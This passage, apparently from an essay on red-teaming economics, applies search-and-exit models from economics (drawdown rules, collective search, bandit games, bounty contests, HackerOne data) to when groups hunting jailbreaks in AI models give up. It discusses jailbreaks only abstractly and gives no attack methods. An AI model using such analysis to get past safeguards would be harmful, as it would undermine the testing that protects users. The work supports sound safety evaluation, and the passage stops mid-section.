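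When neighbouring prizes were similar, participants moved an average of 34 positions along the row after finding a prize below 20 cents, but only 3 after finding one above 80 cents. This doesn't test the drawdown rule, because participants could search in any order, but it suggests a better use for the rule. If a team's results on one kind of attack fall far below its best, the team should probably try another kind before it considers ending the campaign.

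Another group of participants knew that at least one position held a full dollar, so a low prize helped them rule out places where it could be. Malladi and colleagues prove that continuing is always worth at least as much to a searcher who knows this as to one who doesn't. These participants were indeed less likely to stop than others with the same best prize, especially when that prize was between about 50 and 80 cents. They also became more demanding as the search went on.

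A red team may be in a similar position, because the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, which gives the team good reason to believe that its own model has a universal jailbreak too. Bad results would then be a weaker reason to stop than they are in the drawdown model, and could even be a reason to continue. The comparison is imperfect because participants knew that there were exactly 100 positions and how much neighbouring prizes could differ, while a red team has no equivalent information.

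*Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look* (Malladi, 2025) goes further by changing the searcher's payoff, which falls if there was something better to find. This might be true of a firm whose strong competitor searches the same designs thoroughly. For a red team, the competitor would be an attacker. The searcher plans for the worst case and stops when the unexplored options are too similar to the explored ones to hide anything much better. It may also give up if so many options are unfamiliar that searching them all would take too much effort. Only the first reason for stopping would reassure a laboratory about to release a model.

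### What the team leaves unexamined

But suppose all the assumptions of the drawdown model hold, and distance along the path is measured as s = σ² × time. The team then examines an average distance of d² before it stops. In the example, this is 16 units, or four days at 4 units per day.

The gap between the best result and the current one, M − X, starts at zero and can never be negative. Paul Lévy proved that it behaves like reflected Brownian motion, which is a Brownian path with every negative value replaced by its positive counterpart. The team stops when this gap first reaches d. The chance that it gets as far as distance s is therefore the chance that a reflected Brownian path stays below d all the way to s, for which there is a standard series:

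P(reach s) = (4/π) Σₙ [(−1)ⁿ/(2n + 1)] exp(−(2n + 1)²π²s/(8d²)), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

The first term is nearly exact for distances of half d² or more. At s = d² it gives (4/π)e^(−π²/8), or about 37 percent.

| Distance along the path | Days in the example | Chance that the team gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5d² | 2 | 69% |
| d² | 4 | 37% |
| 2d² | 8 | 11% |
| 4d² | 16 | 1% |

Nearly two thirds of searches end before reaching the average distance, because a few very long ones raise the average. If a failure type appears only at distance 2d², the team has an 11 percent chance of finding it, even if it would be easy to recognise.

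If the whole path has length 4d², the team examines about 25 percent of it on average. When the team stops at distance s, its current result is d below its record. The chance that the rest of the path rises above that record, and so contains something worse than the team's best find, is 2(1 − Φ(d/√(4d² − s))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over the possible stopping points, this chance is about 55 percent.

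It can still be right to stop. In the example, examining the entire path would raise the average best find from 4 to 6.4, but it would take sixteen days and cost 8 points, leaving an average loss of 1.6. The drawdown rule leaves an average gain of 2. (On a path that ends, the best policy would be to give up even sooner near the end, when there is less left to find.)

This comparison penalizes the team for every day it searches but not for jailbreaks that somebody else finds later. Under that rule, a single team can follow the best policy for finding the worst failure and still leave three quarters of the path unexamined, more often than not missing a jailbreak worse than any it found.

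## Why teams that search together leave together

A single team that follows the drawdown rule has one limit, which depends on how fast it covers the search path and what a day of searching costs. When several teams search together, each has its own limit because its costs differ, and the speed of the search depends on who is still working. Cetemen and colleagues find in *Collective Progress* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2023) that one team's departure can slow the search so much that others leave at the same moment.

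### Several teams on one path

In the 2022 version of the paper, all the teams move along the same path together, and everybody sees every result. As before, X is the current result, M is the best one so far, and the path has no drift. Each team i chooses an effort σᵢ and pays a cost cᵢ per unit of time, which rises with its effort. A function f combines the efforts of all the teams still searching, and the current result changes according to

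dX = f dB

The joint speed f² replaces a single team's σ². It measures how much of the path the teams cover per unit of time.

A team can leave at any time but can't return. When it leaves, it receives the full value of M, even if another team made the find, and bears its own costs up to that point. It gains nothing from what the others find later. Cetemen and colleagues have in mind cases like a carmaker leaving a research partnership, which builds factories around the best design available at the time and would find it expensive to rebuild them for a later one.

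Each team's effort stays constant until a team leaves. At almost every moment the current result X is below the record M, so effort cannot raise M in the next instant. It only changes how soon the teams reach a new record or a stopping point, and at what cost. Each team therefore minimises its own cost per unit of path, cᵢ/f², taking the others' efforts as given. That ratio does not depend on X or M.

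With constant efforts, each team faces the same problem as a team searching alone, except that f² replaces σ² and cᵢ replaces c. Its limit is

dᵢ = f²/(2cᵢ)

(The proof in the 2022 version contains a slip, and its differential equation would make the limit 2cᵢ/f². The equation should be g′ = f²/(2cᵢ(M − g)), where g is the result at which the team stops. Its solution is the limit that Cetemen and colleagues state.)

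The other teams' effort raises f² without adding to team i's costs. According to a 2021 version of Cetemen and colleagues' paper, each team therefore works less hard than it would alone, because others bear some of the cost, but searches for longer, because it makes more progress at the same cost.

### How one departure leads to others

The team with the smallest limit leaves first. The others would rather continue, but they now have less help. If the joint speed falls, their limits fall too, while the gap between the current result and the record stays the same. Any team whose new limit is no larger than that gap also leaves. Its departure may slow the search again and lead to more departures. The process ends when every remaining team's limit is above the gap, or when no teams are left.

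Nobody in this exit wave learns anything from watching another team go, because all the teams have seen the same results throughout. They leave because they have lost a partner's effort. (Departures can also set off a wave by revealing what a team privately knew, but that is a different mechanism.)

The limits depend on costs and speeds but not on results, so the order of departures is fixed from the start. A laboratory that knew every team's costs could predict who would leave first and who would leave with them, but not when, because the date depends on when the results first fall far enough.

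The order in which searchers leave would not be fixed if every result were an independent draw. *Supplementary Material for “Collective Progress”* (Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv, 2022) covers that case for two searchers, each of whom leaves when a draw is good enough. Whether they leave together depends on luck, because a very good draw satisfies both but a moderately good one may satisfy only one.

Sudden drops in the results could also change the order in which teams leave. Cetemen and colleagues expect the order to hold if breakthroughs are sudden rises of a fixed size, but a large enough fall can push several teams past their limits at once. Red-teaming scores fall this way whenever the model refuses a request. Several groups might therefore leave a real campaign together even if none relied on the others' help.

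Teams might also leave together simply because each expects the others to go. Cetemen and colleagues set these outcomes aside as coordination failures, but some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) ran a laboratory experiment in which pairs worked on shared projects with uncertain results and could leave. When leaving was easy, too many people did, partly because they overestimated how likely their partner was to leave and didn't want to be left alone in the project. Pairs did better overall when leaving was hard.

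### A contractor and an institute

Suppose a contractor and a government institute search a model together, and each puts in a fixed effort. Together they cover 4 units of path per month, but either one alone would cover only 1. A month of searching costs the contractor 2 severity points and the institute 1. The formula for dᵢ gives these limits:

| | Contractor | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per month | 2 | 1 |
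| Limit while both search | 1 | 2 |
| Limit when searching alone | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The contractor leaves when the current result is 1 point below the best. With the contractor's help, the institute would have continued until the gap was 2 points, but on its own it stops at 0.5. Since the gap is already 1 point, the institute leaves at the same moment.

Cetemen and colleagues compare outcomes like this with what a planner would choose to maximise the teams' combined payoff. When n teams all leave together, the planner's limit is

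d = nf²/(2 × total cost)

In the example, this is (2 × 4)/(2 × 3) = 4/3. The planner would also end both searches at the same time, but later. Since the average path length is d², the teams examine 1 unit of path on average when they decide for themselves and about 1.78 under the planner. They therefore examine 44 percent less than they should, and the average search lasts about a week instead of 13 days.

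The difference in payoffs is much smaller. A team's average payoff under a shared limit d is d − cᵢd²/f², which gives:

| | Limit of 1 | Limit of 4/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's average payoff | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Institute's average payoff | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Combined payoff | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Average path examined | 1 | 1.78 |

Leaving early loses the teams only about 6 percent of the combined payoff, because the extra searching would cost nearly as much as it would add to the best find. The last row matters more to a laboratory that wants coverage, because a failure type on the unexamined part of the path stays in the model whether or not it would have been a new record.

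### Paying the right team to stay

A subsidy to the contractor can correct the early exit. If the laboratory pays 0.5 of the contractor's monthly cost, that cost falls to 1.5 and the contractor's limit rises to 4/(2 × 1.5) = 4/3, the limit the planner would choose. The contractor's exit ends the search for both teams, and the contractor now bears half of the total cost of 3. It therefore weighs one best find against half the total cost, which gives the same limit as the planner's comparison of two best finds against the full cost.

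The same subsidy would achieve nothing if it went to the institute. The institute's monthly cost would fall to 0.5 and its limit when searching alone would rise to 1, but the gap is already 1 when the contractor leaves, so the institute would still leave. Cetemen and colleagues note more generally that subsidising particular members can change the whole sequence of departures. A laboratory therefore has to work out which team's exit triggers the others, and that team may not be the one that asks for money.

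The institute could itself pay the contractor to stay, since the institute gains 0.14 from the longer search and the contractor loses only 0.06. A payment of 0.5 a month would be too much, because it would reduce the institute's own average payoff from 0.75 to 0.67. A smaller lump sum could benefit both if the contractor kept its promise to stay, but the institute can't enforce that promise without a contract. Cetemen and colleagues note that teams can punish a partner who works too little by working less themselves, but a partner who has already left no longer needs their effort.

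A team can leave too early even without an exit wave, so a laboratory should not conclude that it should stop teams from leaving together. If either team could cover 3 units of path a month alone, while their joint speed was still 4, the contractor would again leave at a gap of 1. The institute's limit alone would now be 1.5, so it would stay. The planner's formula for separate exits would have the contractor leave at 1.2 and the institute at 1.5, so the contractor would still leave too early.

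In both versions, the loss arises because the contractor ignores what its searching is worth to the institute. The loss does less damage to coverage when the institute stays. The institute then carries on to the same limit whether the contractor leaves at 1 or at 1.2, so the average path examined is 1.5² = 2.25 units either way and only the pace of the search changes. Coverage depends mostly on how far the last team goes, and an exit wave is dangerous because every team may stop at the same place.

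With fixed efforts, the institute stays if the contractor's cost divided by the institute's cost is greater than their joint speed divided by the institute's speed alone. If the joint speed is 4 and the institute's speed alone is 1, the contractor would have to cost more than four times as much as the institute. Cetemen and colleagues find the same critical value of four in their two-member example with fixed efforts. A wave is therefore most likely between teams that have similar costs and depend heavily on each other.

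### When teams choose their own effort

Real teams can also reduce their effort without leaving the search. How much they reduce it depends on whether their efforts are substitutes or complements. Two red teams that try the same kinds of attack are close to substitutes, since either can do the other's work. A team that writes attacks and a team that builds the software to run them are complements, because neither gets far if the other does little.

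Cetemen and colleagues show that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, each team works less hard in a larger group if the teams' efforts are substitutes. When one team leaves, the others each do more, but their joint speed still falls. The planner would instead ask each team for the most effort while the group is large, because each team's work then benefits more partners. For any group that would search together both under the planner and on its own, the planner's limit is at least as large as the one the teams choose.

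Cetemen and colleagues give an example with three members, in which effort costs rise exponentially and efforts are perfect substitutes. If the members behave alike, their total effort is 2, the same as any one of them would put in alone. The planner would have them put in 6. Search speed is proportional to the square of total effort, so they cover a ninth as much path per unit of time as they should. In the slot-machine model of Keller, Rady and Cripps, extra searchers also add nothing to total effort.

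This example also shows that members sometimes leave separately when it would be better for them to leave together. Suppose the second member's costs are half the first's and the third's are a quarter. By the formulas for this example, the member with the highest costs leaves first, and the other two later leave together. The planner would keep all three searching until the end. The member with the highest costs has no reason to count the benefit the other two would get if it stayed.

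Team members may leave together or one at a time, depending on whether their efforts are substitutes or complements. Cetemen and colleagues compare two members, one of whom finds effort much more burdensome than the other. With substitutes, that member does very little and relies on the other. The hard-working member therefore bears the larger total burden and wants to stop sooner. Once it leaves, its partner can't gain by continuing alone, so both stop. With complements, neither can gain much by relying on the other, so their efforts are more similar. The member who finds effort more burdensome then leaves first, and the other continues.

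In this example, a joint departure is a sign of substitutes and separate departures are a sign of complements. Cetemen and colleagues suggest that economists could use departures to estimate costs and how much partners depend on one another. A laboratory should be careful about drawing such conclusions from red teams' departures, since teams may leave on the same day because their contracts end or the model is due for release.

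A partner with higher costs can therefore be more useful than a cheaper one if its costs rise more slowly as it works harder, because it will then choose to do more. Cetemen and colleagues prove this for a two-member team whose efforts are substitutes. In red-teaming, an expensive automated system that costs little more to run at full capacity may be a better partner than a cheap group of people who charge heavily for overtime.

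These results all assume that a team can't return after leaving. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) studies players who can switch between exploring a shared path and earning money from the best technology found so far. They too tolerate larger falls in the results than a lone searcher would, because a success may bring the others back to help. But when all the players follow the same strategy, this tolerance keeps growing with team size only if exploration is cheap and the prospects are good enough. Otherwise, beyond a certain size, adding players doesn't change how far results can fall before everyone stops, and the group as a whole explores more slowly.

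Li finds that players can do better by taking turns when results are poor. When they take turns, larger teams tolerate more failure at any exploration cost, because more players share the burden of continuing the search. However, progress can be slow. A red-teaming campaign might use the same idea near the end, with one group working each week while the others wait, instead of all the groups stopping for good.

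### Penalties for finishing late

Staying on may be less attractive if the team that finishes last gets a smaller reward. Cetemen and colleagues study two teams in which the first to leave receives M and the other receives only αM, with α below 1. They had markets in mind, where the first firm with a new product may capture customers whom a later one can't easily win back. The penalty doesn't affect the timing of the first exit, but it makes the other team more likely to leave at the same time.

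In the version of the example where either team alone covers 3 units of path a month, the institute would normally stay when the contractor leaves. A 10 percent penalty reduces the institute's limit from 1.5 to 1.35, which is still above the gap of 1 at which the contractor leaves. But if the institute stays, it also gives up 10 percent of the best find so far. By Cetemen and colleagues' formula, staying is worthwhile only if that find is below about 0.41. The best find at this point averages 1 but is below 0.41 in only about a third of searches, so the penalty makes the teams leave together about two thirds of the time.

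If the penalty reduced the reward only for improvements made after the contractor left, the institute would lose nothing on earlier finds. Its limit would still be 1.35, and it would always stay for a while. The reduction would have to reach a third before the institute left with the contractor every time. A bounty programme that wants to pay less for late finds should therefore protect the rewards that hunters have already earned.

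### How well the model fits red-teaming groups

The model treats the teams as moving along one path, but red-teaming groups often search different places. If a contractor tests requests about biological weapons while an institute tests requests about hacking, losing one may not slow the other, so neither would have a reason to leave because the other did. The mechanism requires teams to depend on each other, for example through a shared library of attacks, an expert whom several groups consult, or software that one group maintains for everyone. The group that supplies these things is probably the most likely to lead others to leave if it departs.

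Even when groups share a path, they may help each other less than they do in the model. In the model's simplest form, speed is the square of the teams' combined effort, so two equal teams cover four times as much path as one. Two red teams that merely divided the work would cover twice as much. At that speed, the contractor in the original example would leave at a gap of 0.5, which is exactly the institute's limit when it searches alone. The two would still leave together, but the institute would stay if its costs were slightly lower.

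Groups may also be unable to see one another's results. A contractor may have to keep its finds confidential, or a laboratory may separate the groups so they don't copy each other. A group then doesn't know the best find so far or the current gap, so it can't apply its limit to the joint search.

A team may not know its position on the path. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) contrasts models in which a searcher observes the value of each new option with one in which failure gives only imperfect information about an approach. Jailbreaking is often more like the second. An attack that has failed fifty times may be useless or may work on the next try, so a run of refusals doesn't reliably measure how far the results have fallen.

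A group that has left a campaign can still benefit from what the others find, a possibility that Cetemen and colleagues rule out. A government institute, for instance, wants the model to be safe regardless of who finds its weaknesses. Xu (*Strategic exits in stochastic partnerships*, 2026) studies two partners in a joint project whose profitability rises and falls at random. A partner who leaves no longer pays its costs but still gets part of the revenue while the other continues.

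When profitability is low, one partner's departure makes the other leave immediately, so neither can gain by leaving first. When profitability is somewhat higher, the remaining partner would carry on alone, and each would rather be the one who leaves. If either plans to leave, the other tries to leave slightly earlier, so cooperation breaks down wherever profitability makes leaving first an advantage. Higher profitability can therefore make both partners worse off. Xu finds that this happens when the temptation to free-ride is strong and the partners depend on each other moderately. If they depend on each other heavily enough, neither leaves to free-ride, because the other couldn't keep the project going.

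The partners in Xu's model earn a continuous income and are not searching for a best find, so the comparison with red-teaming is loose. Still, it suggests that groups that could easily continue without one another may have more reason to leave early than Cetemen and colleagues' model implies. Xu also shows that both partners can gain if one commits not to leave first. In a red-teaming campaign, the laboratory's own team is the obvious group to promise this, since it usually has to stay until the release anyway.

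Rewards in red-teaming also differ from those in *Collective Progress*, where every team gets the full value of the best find, whoever made it. A bounty hunter earns money only from their own finds. The planner in *Collective Progress* counts the value of the best find once for each team, which is reasonable for carmakers because each can build a car from the same discovery. But a laboratory has one model to repair and may count each jailbreak only once.

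If the laboratory in the example counts the best find only once, it compares that find with the total cost of 3 a month, and its ideal limit changes to 4/(2 × 3), or about 0.67. If both teams valued the find as much as the laboratory did, they would stop at a gap of 1, which is too late, and subsidising the contractor would make things worse. But if each team received only a quarter of what the find was worth to the laboratory, both would stop at 0.25, which is much too early. Teams stop too early when their share is below two thirds and too late when it is above, so the laboratory should work out that share before paying anyone to stay.

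## When groups search separately and watch one another leave

In the drawdown models, something better always lies further along the path, and the searcher only has to decide when looking for it is no longer worthwhile. But a red team attacking a well-defended model may doubt that any jailbreak is left to find. Economists study this kind of doubt with bandit problems, which are models based on slot machines, like those of Bolton and Harris.

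Each player repeatedly chooses between the machine, a risky option of unknown quality, and a safe option with a known payoff. In the version by Keller and colleagues, only a good machine ever pays out, and it does so at random moments, so each attempt without a win makes players slightly less confident that the machine is good. In Bolton and Harris's version, payoffs fluctuate continuously, so players get a little good or bad news at every moment.

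For a red team, the risky option is another day of searching. The remaining belief is the probability, given all results so far, that an unfound jailbreak exists. Suppose that it starts at p₀, and that if a jailbreak exists, each group finds it at an average rate of λ per day. The chance that A team-days produce no find is e^(−λA) if there is a jailbreak and 1 if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the remaining belief is then

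p = p₀e^(−λA) / (p₀e^(−λA) + 1 − p₀)

Only the total number of team-days affects the belief here, so four groups that each fail for ten days lower it as much as one group that fails for forty.

### When the groups should give up

The simplest case is a race. A team-day costs c, the first group to find a jailbreak earns r, and the find ends the search. Another team-day has a probability pλ of success, so its expected reward is pλr. A group should continue while this exceeds c, which means that it stops when the remaining belief falls to

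p = c/(λr)

Once a group's belief that success is possible falls below this point, it has no reason to keep searching in the hope of better prospects, because the belief can only fall further until somebody succeeds. It also has no reason to wait while others search, because it earns nothing from a rival's find. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) prove in *Contests for Experimentation* that contestants behave this way when everyone sees each success immediately and the winner takes the whole prize.

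Suppose a group would need 50 days on average to find a jailbreak if one existed, so λ is 0.02. A team-day costs $1,000, the reward is $250,000, and the groups start out thinking a jailbreak is as likely as not. They stop at a belief of 1,000/(0.02 × 250,000), or 20 percent. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the number of team-days needed to reach a belief p:

A = (1/λ) ln[p₀(1 − p) / ((1 − p₀)p)]

Reaching 20 percent takes about 69 team-days. The laboratory has much more at stake. If finding and fixing the jailbreak would avoid $5 million of harm, the search should continue until the belief falls to 1 percent, which takes about 230 team-days.

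| Team-days without a find | Remaining belief | Smallest reward that justifies another day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $100,000 |
| 35 | 33% | $150,000 |
| 69 | 20% | $250,000 |
| 147 | 5% | $1 million |
| 230 | 1% | $5 million |

If a jailbreak exists, groups that stop after 69 team-days find it 75 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for groups that continue to 230. The longer search costs about $86,000 more on average and raises the overall chance of finding a jailbreak from 37.5 to 49.5 percent, an increase worth about $600,000 to the laboratory.

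Hiring more groups doesn't close this gap. Halac and colleagues prove that the chance of success in such a race is the same for any number of contestants. Four groups reach 69 team-days in about 17 days and eight in about 9, but the groups stop at the same belief in both cases.

The laboratory can instead raise the reward or pay part of the cost. A wage of $950 a day would leave each group with a net cost of $50, and a reward of $250,000 would then keep it searching until the belief fell to 1 percent. The laboratory would need to check that the groups were searching, since it would be paying for almost all of their time either way.

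These results depend heavily on λ, which nobody knows in advance. With the same cost and reward, groups would search for 41 team-days if λ were 0.01 (finding an existing jailbreak 33 percent of the time), 69 if it were 0.02 (75 percent) and 49 if it were 0.05 (91 percent). If λ were 0.008 or less, they would never start. A hard jailbreak is therefore more likely to stay in the model, both because a day of searching is less likely to find it and because the groups stop at a higher estimated probability that it exists.

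Groups can also be wrong about λ. If they assume 0.02 and the true rate is 0.005, they leave after 69 team-days believing that the chance of a jailbreak is 20 percent when it is about 41 percent. Because the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, a group might also reasonably start with a belief of 90 percent instead of 50. The group would then need about 179 team-days to reach 20 percent.

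The example also assumes that λ stays constant and that the laboratory wants only one find. A laboratory that wants coverage would have to restart the calculation after each find. The most generous assumption is that every group could eventually find any jailbreak that exists. If none of their methods can find a particular jailbreak, no number of failed days is evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Why groups rely on one another

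A government institute and a laboratory's own team both benefit when anyone finds a jailbreak, unlike rivals in a race, who gain nothing from each other's success. Suppose four groups each gain $250,000 when any of them finds a jailbreak. Together they gain $1 million, so they should search until their belief that there is one to find falls to 5 percent. But each group weighs only its own $250,000 against the $1,000 it pays for another day of searching, which favors stopping at 20 percent. Keller and colleagues prove more generally that, at the belief where N players should jointly stop, one more experiment is worth to each player only 1/N of what it costs the player who runs it.

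Taking turns can help, but a known final turn weakens the incentive to search. Whoever searches last can't rely on anyone to follow, so they have no reason to do more than a lone searcher would. Keller and colleagues show that if the players change roles a finite number of times, the search therefore ends at the same belief as it would with one player. The players can get close to the best total amount of searching only if they alternate endlessly, in shorter and shorter turns. Each player then does its part because the others won't start their next turns otherwise. A real campaign can't divide its last week into infinitely many shifts, but it could avoid announcing which group will have the last one.

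Bolton and Harris's players also have a motive to search more now, because doing so brings forward the others' discoveries. This encouragement effect disappears in Keller and colleagues' model, because after a win there is nothing left to learn. It returns in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010), where bad machines can also pay out, but less often. A partial jailbreak is probably more like a win on one of these machines, since it makes a complete jailbreak more likely without proving that one exists. Groups that can share partial successes may therefore have more reason to keep searching than the simple example implies.

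Free-riding isn't inevitable, even in theory. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady prove that efficient equilibria exist whenever payoffs have a continuously fluctuating part, as in Bolton and Harris's model. The proof does not guarantee that players will settle on such an equilibrium.

When partners who leave still benefit from those who stay, as in Xu's model of a joint project, cooperation depends on how much revenue a leaver keeps. In one numerical example, running the project alone doubles a partner's cost and leaves its revenue unchanged. The partners can then sustain cooperation only if a leaver would keep no more than about 70 percent of its revenue; above that, leaving is too attractive.

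If one partner promises not to leave first, the other no longer has to hurry, so it leaves in fewer circumstances. Xu proves that the partner who makes the promise also gains if three conditions hold: the partners would otherwise have raced to leave, a partner left alone earns no more than it did before the other left, and the project is currently profitable enough. The second condition is plausible for a laboratory's own team. It may fail for a bounty hunter, who has fewer rivals for the next prize once the others have left.

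### What a departure reveals

So far we have assumed that every group knows the others' results. If groups instead keep their results confidential but can see who is still searching, a group's departure gives the others a clue about what it found.

Suppose a contractor and a government institute search separately for the same kind of jailbreak. Each is paid $250,000 for finding one, even if the other has found one too, and a group that succeeds stays to look for more. A day of searching costs the institute $1,000 and the contractor $1,650, so the institute gives up when it puts the chance that a jailbreak exists at 20 percent, and the contractor gives up at 33 percent. The contractor finds nothing for about 35 days and leaves. The institute has also found nothing, and from its own results alone it would put the chance at 33 percent. But it can infer from the contractor's departure that the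 contractor found nothing either. The institute's estimate falls to just under 20 percent, and it leaves too.

If the two had shared their results, the contractor would have left after about 18 days and the institute would have continued alone until about day 52. Total team-days would have been almost the same, but there would have been no exit wave. The example ignores the value of waiting to see what the other group does, which the full models include. This kind of wave can occur without any loss of joint effort, since the contractor's departure doesn't slow the institute down.

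This inference depends on the institute knowing why the contractor left. If the contract was going to end on day 35 whatever the results, the departure is not evidence, and the institute's belief stays at 33 percent. If a successful contractor would have moved to another job half the time anyway, the belief falls only to about 27 percent, and the institute stays. A laboratory that sees a group leave for unrelated reasons should therefore tell the other groups, because they may otherwise mistake the departure for a sign of poor results.

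*Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact* (Caplin and Leahy, 1994) describes a similar process in markets. At first, everyone carries on as usual and keeps what they know to themselves. Once the private news is bad enough, some change course, and the others react to what this reveals. An outsider who watched only the first stage would see a calm market, just as a laboratory might see four groups still searching when each had privately almost given up.

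### Leaving too early and too late

Such waves can pool private information well, but the timing may be poor. *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2004) studies players who see their own payoffs and one another's exits, and who can't return after leaving. One example is a fishing fleet at night, where each crew can count the other boats but can't see their catch. With two players, the longer one stays, the worse the other's private news must be for it to leave. If the machine is bad, everybody eventually leaves. If it is good, there is some chance that nobody ever leaves.

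With very many players, some leave after a bad first result, and more do so if the machine is bad. The rest can therefore infer almost with certainty from the number of departures whether the machine is good, and act on that in the next round. Those who left a good machine too early lose out. A red-teaming campaign with four groups is too small for this kind of inference, since one departure out of four could easily be bad luck.

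Murto and Välimäki find that the information comes out in bursts. In their model, a player's own machine may be bad even if most are good, much as one group's methods may fail against a model that others can break. Most of the time few players leave, and each is somewhat reassured by seeing the others stay. When someone does leave, the rest become more pessimistic and want to leave too. But if they all left at once, their departures would reveal so much that any one of them would do better to wait a moment and watch. They therefore leave at random, in several quick rounds. The wave of departures ends when nobody leaves in a round, which restores some confidence, or when every player without a win has left.

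Murto and Välimäki prove that in very large groups, the timing of a wave of departures depends on whether most machines are likely to be good. If they are, almost all the players who haven't had a win leave as if they had known this from the start. If most are likely to be bad, the players find out too late, because seeing others stay has encouraged them to stay too. In red-teaming terms, groups would waste the most time on the models that were hardest to break, though a laboratory that wants coverage may not mind.

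Keeping results private also hurts the searchers. Murto and Välimäki report in *Learning in a Model of Exit*, an earlier version of the paper, that even when almost everybody eventually makes the right choice, all the players do much worse than they would by sharing information.

The players can't return in these models, which removes one temptation to free-ride. If they could return, a player might stop searching, watch the others, and come back when the prospects improved. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) allow players to return in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, where two players take turns choosing between a safe and a risky option. Each sees the other's choices but not the results. They prove that the players always experiment at least as much as they would if the results were public.

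This happens because a player who keeps searching might already have succeeded, so the other stays more hopeful than it would if it could see the failures. A player can exploit this by continuing after a run of failures to make the other believe that it has found something. Renault and colleagues show that when neither player randomises, the total number of experiments is between two fewer than the social optimum and twice the optimum. If it were best to stop after ten failed experiments, the players would stop after between eight and twenty.

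A laboratory that mainly worries about missed jailbreaks should therefore hesitate before giving every group a live list of the others' failures. The result comes from a model with two players and one thing to find, and nobody seems to have tested it on red teams.

### Sharing the prize and hiding the results

A laboratory that pays for finds can choose both who gets the money and what the groups learn while they search. The usual arrangement pays only the first finder. Halac and colleagues prove that with such a prize, announcing every success immediately is best. Otherwise, groups search less because they worry that another group has already won.

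They also find that the laboratory can do better by instead announcing nothing until the end and dividing the prize equally among all the groups that succeeded. A group that has failed then doesn't know that the others have failed too, so it remains more optimistic. And if another group has succeeded, a jailbreak certainly exists and part of the prize is still available. Neither change helps by itself. If the laboratory shares the prize but announces successes, the extra encouragement to search comes only after a group has succeeded, when the laboratory no longer needs it.

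Under the hidden, shared prize w, each of N groups that hasn't succeeded stops after T days, where

[(1 − e^(−NλT)) / (N(1 − e^(−λT)))] × p_T × λw = c

The bracketed term is the share of the prize that a successful group expects to receive, and p_T is the belief of a group that knows only about its own T days of failure. For four groups and a prize of $250,000, T is about 26 days. A group that has failed for that long still puts the chance of a jailbreak at 37 percent, and it expects to keep 54 percent of the prize if it succeeds. Another day of searching is therefore worth 0.37 × 0.54 × $5,000, or about $1,000, which is what it costs.

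In the public race, the same four groups would each have stopped after about 17 days. Hiding the results and sharing the prize raises the chance of finding an existing jailbreak from 75 to 88 percent for the same prize money. The groups' search costs are higher because some keep searching after another has succeeded. Repeat finds have no value in Halac and colleagues' model, but a laboratory can use them to estimate how many jailbreaks remain.

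The hidden contest works only if the prize is large enough. Halac and colleagues prove that, among contests that never pay a later finder more than an earlier one, it is the best design if λw/N is greater than c. With four groups in the example, this requires a prize above $200,000. If the prize is below $100,000, another day of searching is unprofitable even for a group that would share the prize with only one other, and the public race is best. Between these amounts, the laboratory should stay silent until a set number of groups have succeeded, then announce that they have. For a prize of $120,000, that number is two.

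Adding groups to a hidden contest does not always help. In one of Halac and colleagues' examples, the chance of success is highest with three contestants and declines as more join, although the hidden contest still beats the public one with as many as thirteen contestants.

### How bug hunters leave

The closest evidence on real departures comes from software bug bounties, where companies pay outside researchers for each security flaw they report. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) collected the dates and amounts of rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. The data run from the platform's start in December 2013 to February 2016.

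Most programmes had a burst of finds within weeks of launch, followed by a slow decline. Across the 35 programmes, the weekly number of rewarded finds fell roughly in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the number of weeks since launch. By this formula, a programme produces about 40 percent as many finds in its tenth week as in its first, and about 21 percent as many after a year. There were exceptions, such as Twitter's programme, which produced finds at an almost constant rate, and the social network VKontakte's, which peaked months after launch.

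Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers move to newer programmes because their chance of finding another bug falls faster than the rewards rise. Suppose each find lowers a researcher's chance of another by 20 percent and raises the next reward by 10 percent. The expected payoff then falls by 12 percent with every find, and a new programme soon looks better. On average, HackerOne launched a new public programme every 57 days, so researchers rarely waited long for one.

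In the worked example, a better opportunity elsewhere has the same effect as a higher cost. A bounty hunter who could earn $1,500 a day on another programme, after expenses, would need an expected reward of $2,500 to justify another day and would leave at a belief of 50 percent instead of 20. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) find a similar pattern in a two-player bandit model. In equilibria with simple cut-offs, the player with the better safe option experiments less. Several hunters may therefore leave a model in the same week because a rival laboratory has opened a higher-paying bounty. Their departure would not give the laboratory or the remaining groups any evidence that the model was safe.

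A laboratory could try to keep hunters searching by raising the reward over time. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Andy Ozment in which the reward for a bug starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports it. Hunters may wait for a larger reward, but they risk a rival reporting the bug first. In the worked example, a steady rise would eventually be too slow. After A team-days without a find, the reward needed to justify another day of searching is $50,000 × (1 + e^(0.02A)), which roughly doubles every 35 team-days once the search is well under way.

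The bounty data are a weak test of the exit models because they record only successful searches. A researcher who spent a month on a programme, found nothing and left does not appear in them. Finds also decline both because fewer people are searching and because fewer easy bugs are left, and the dates of rewards can't separate these causes or show whether one researcher left because another did.

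The race model predicts that extra searchers make the search faster without making success more likely. Findings by Maillart and colleagues cast doubt on this. The number of bugs rises more than proportionally with the number of researchers enrolled, while each researcher can expect to find only a limited number. They attribute this to differences in skill and outlook, which let one person see a bug that others would miss. If red-teaming groups differ in the same way, a fifth group could be worth hiring even after the first four have given up, provided it searches differently.

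## How far the groups miss the same failures

In the worked examples so far, each team-day without a find lowered the belief that a jailbreak remained by the same amount, whichever group did the searching. That assumption is too optimistic even if the groups never talk to each other. A jailbreak that one group has missed is probably hard to find, so the next group will probably miss it too.

### Why separate groups fail together

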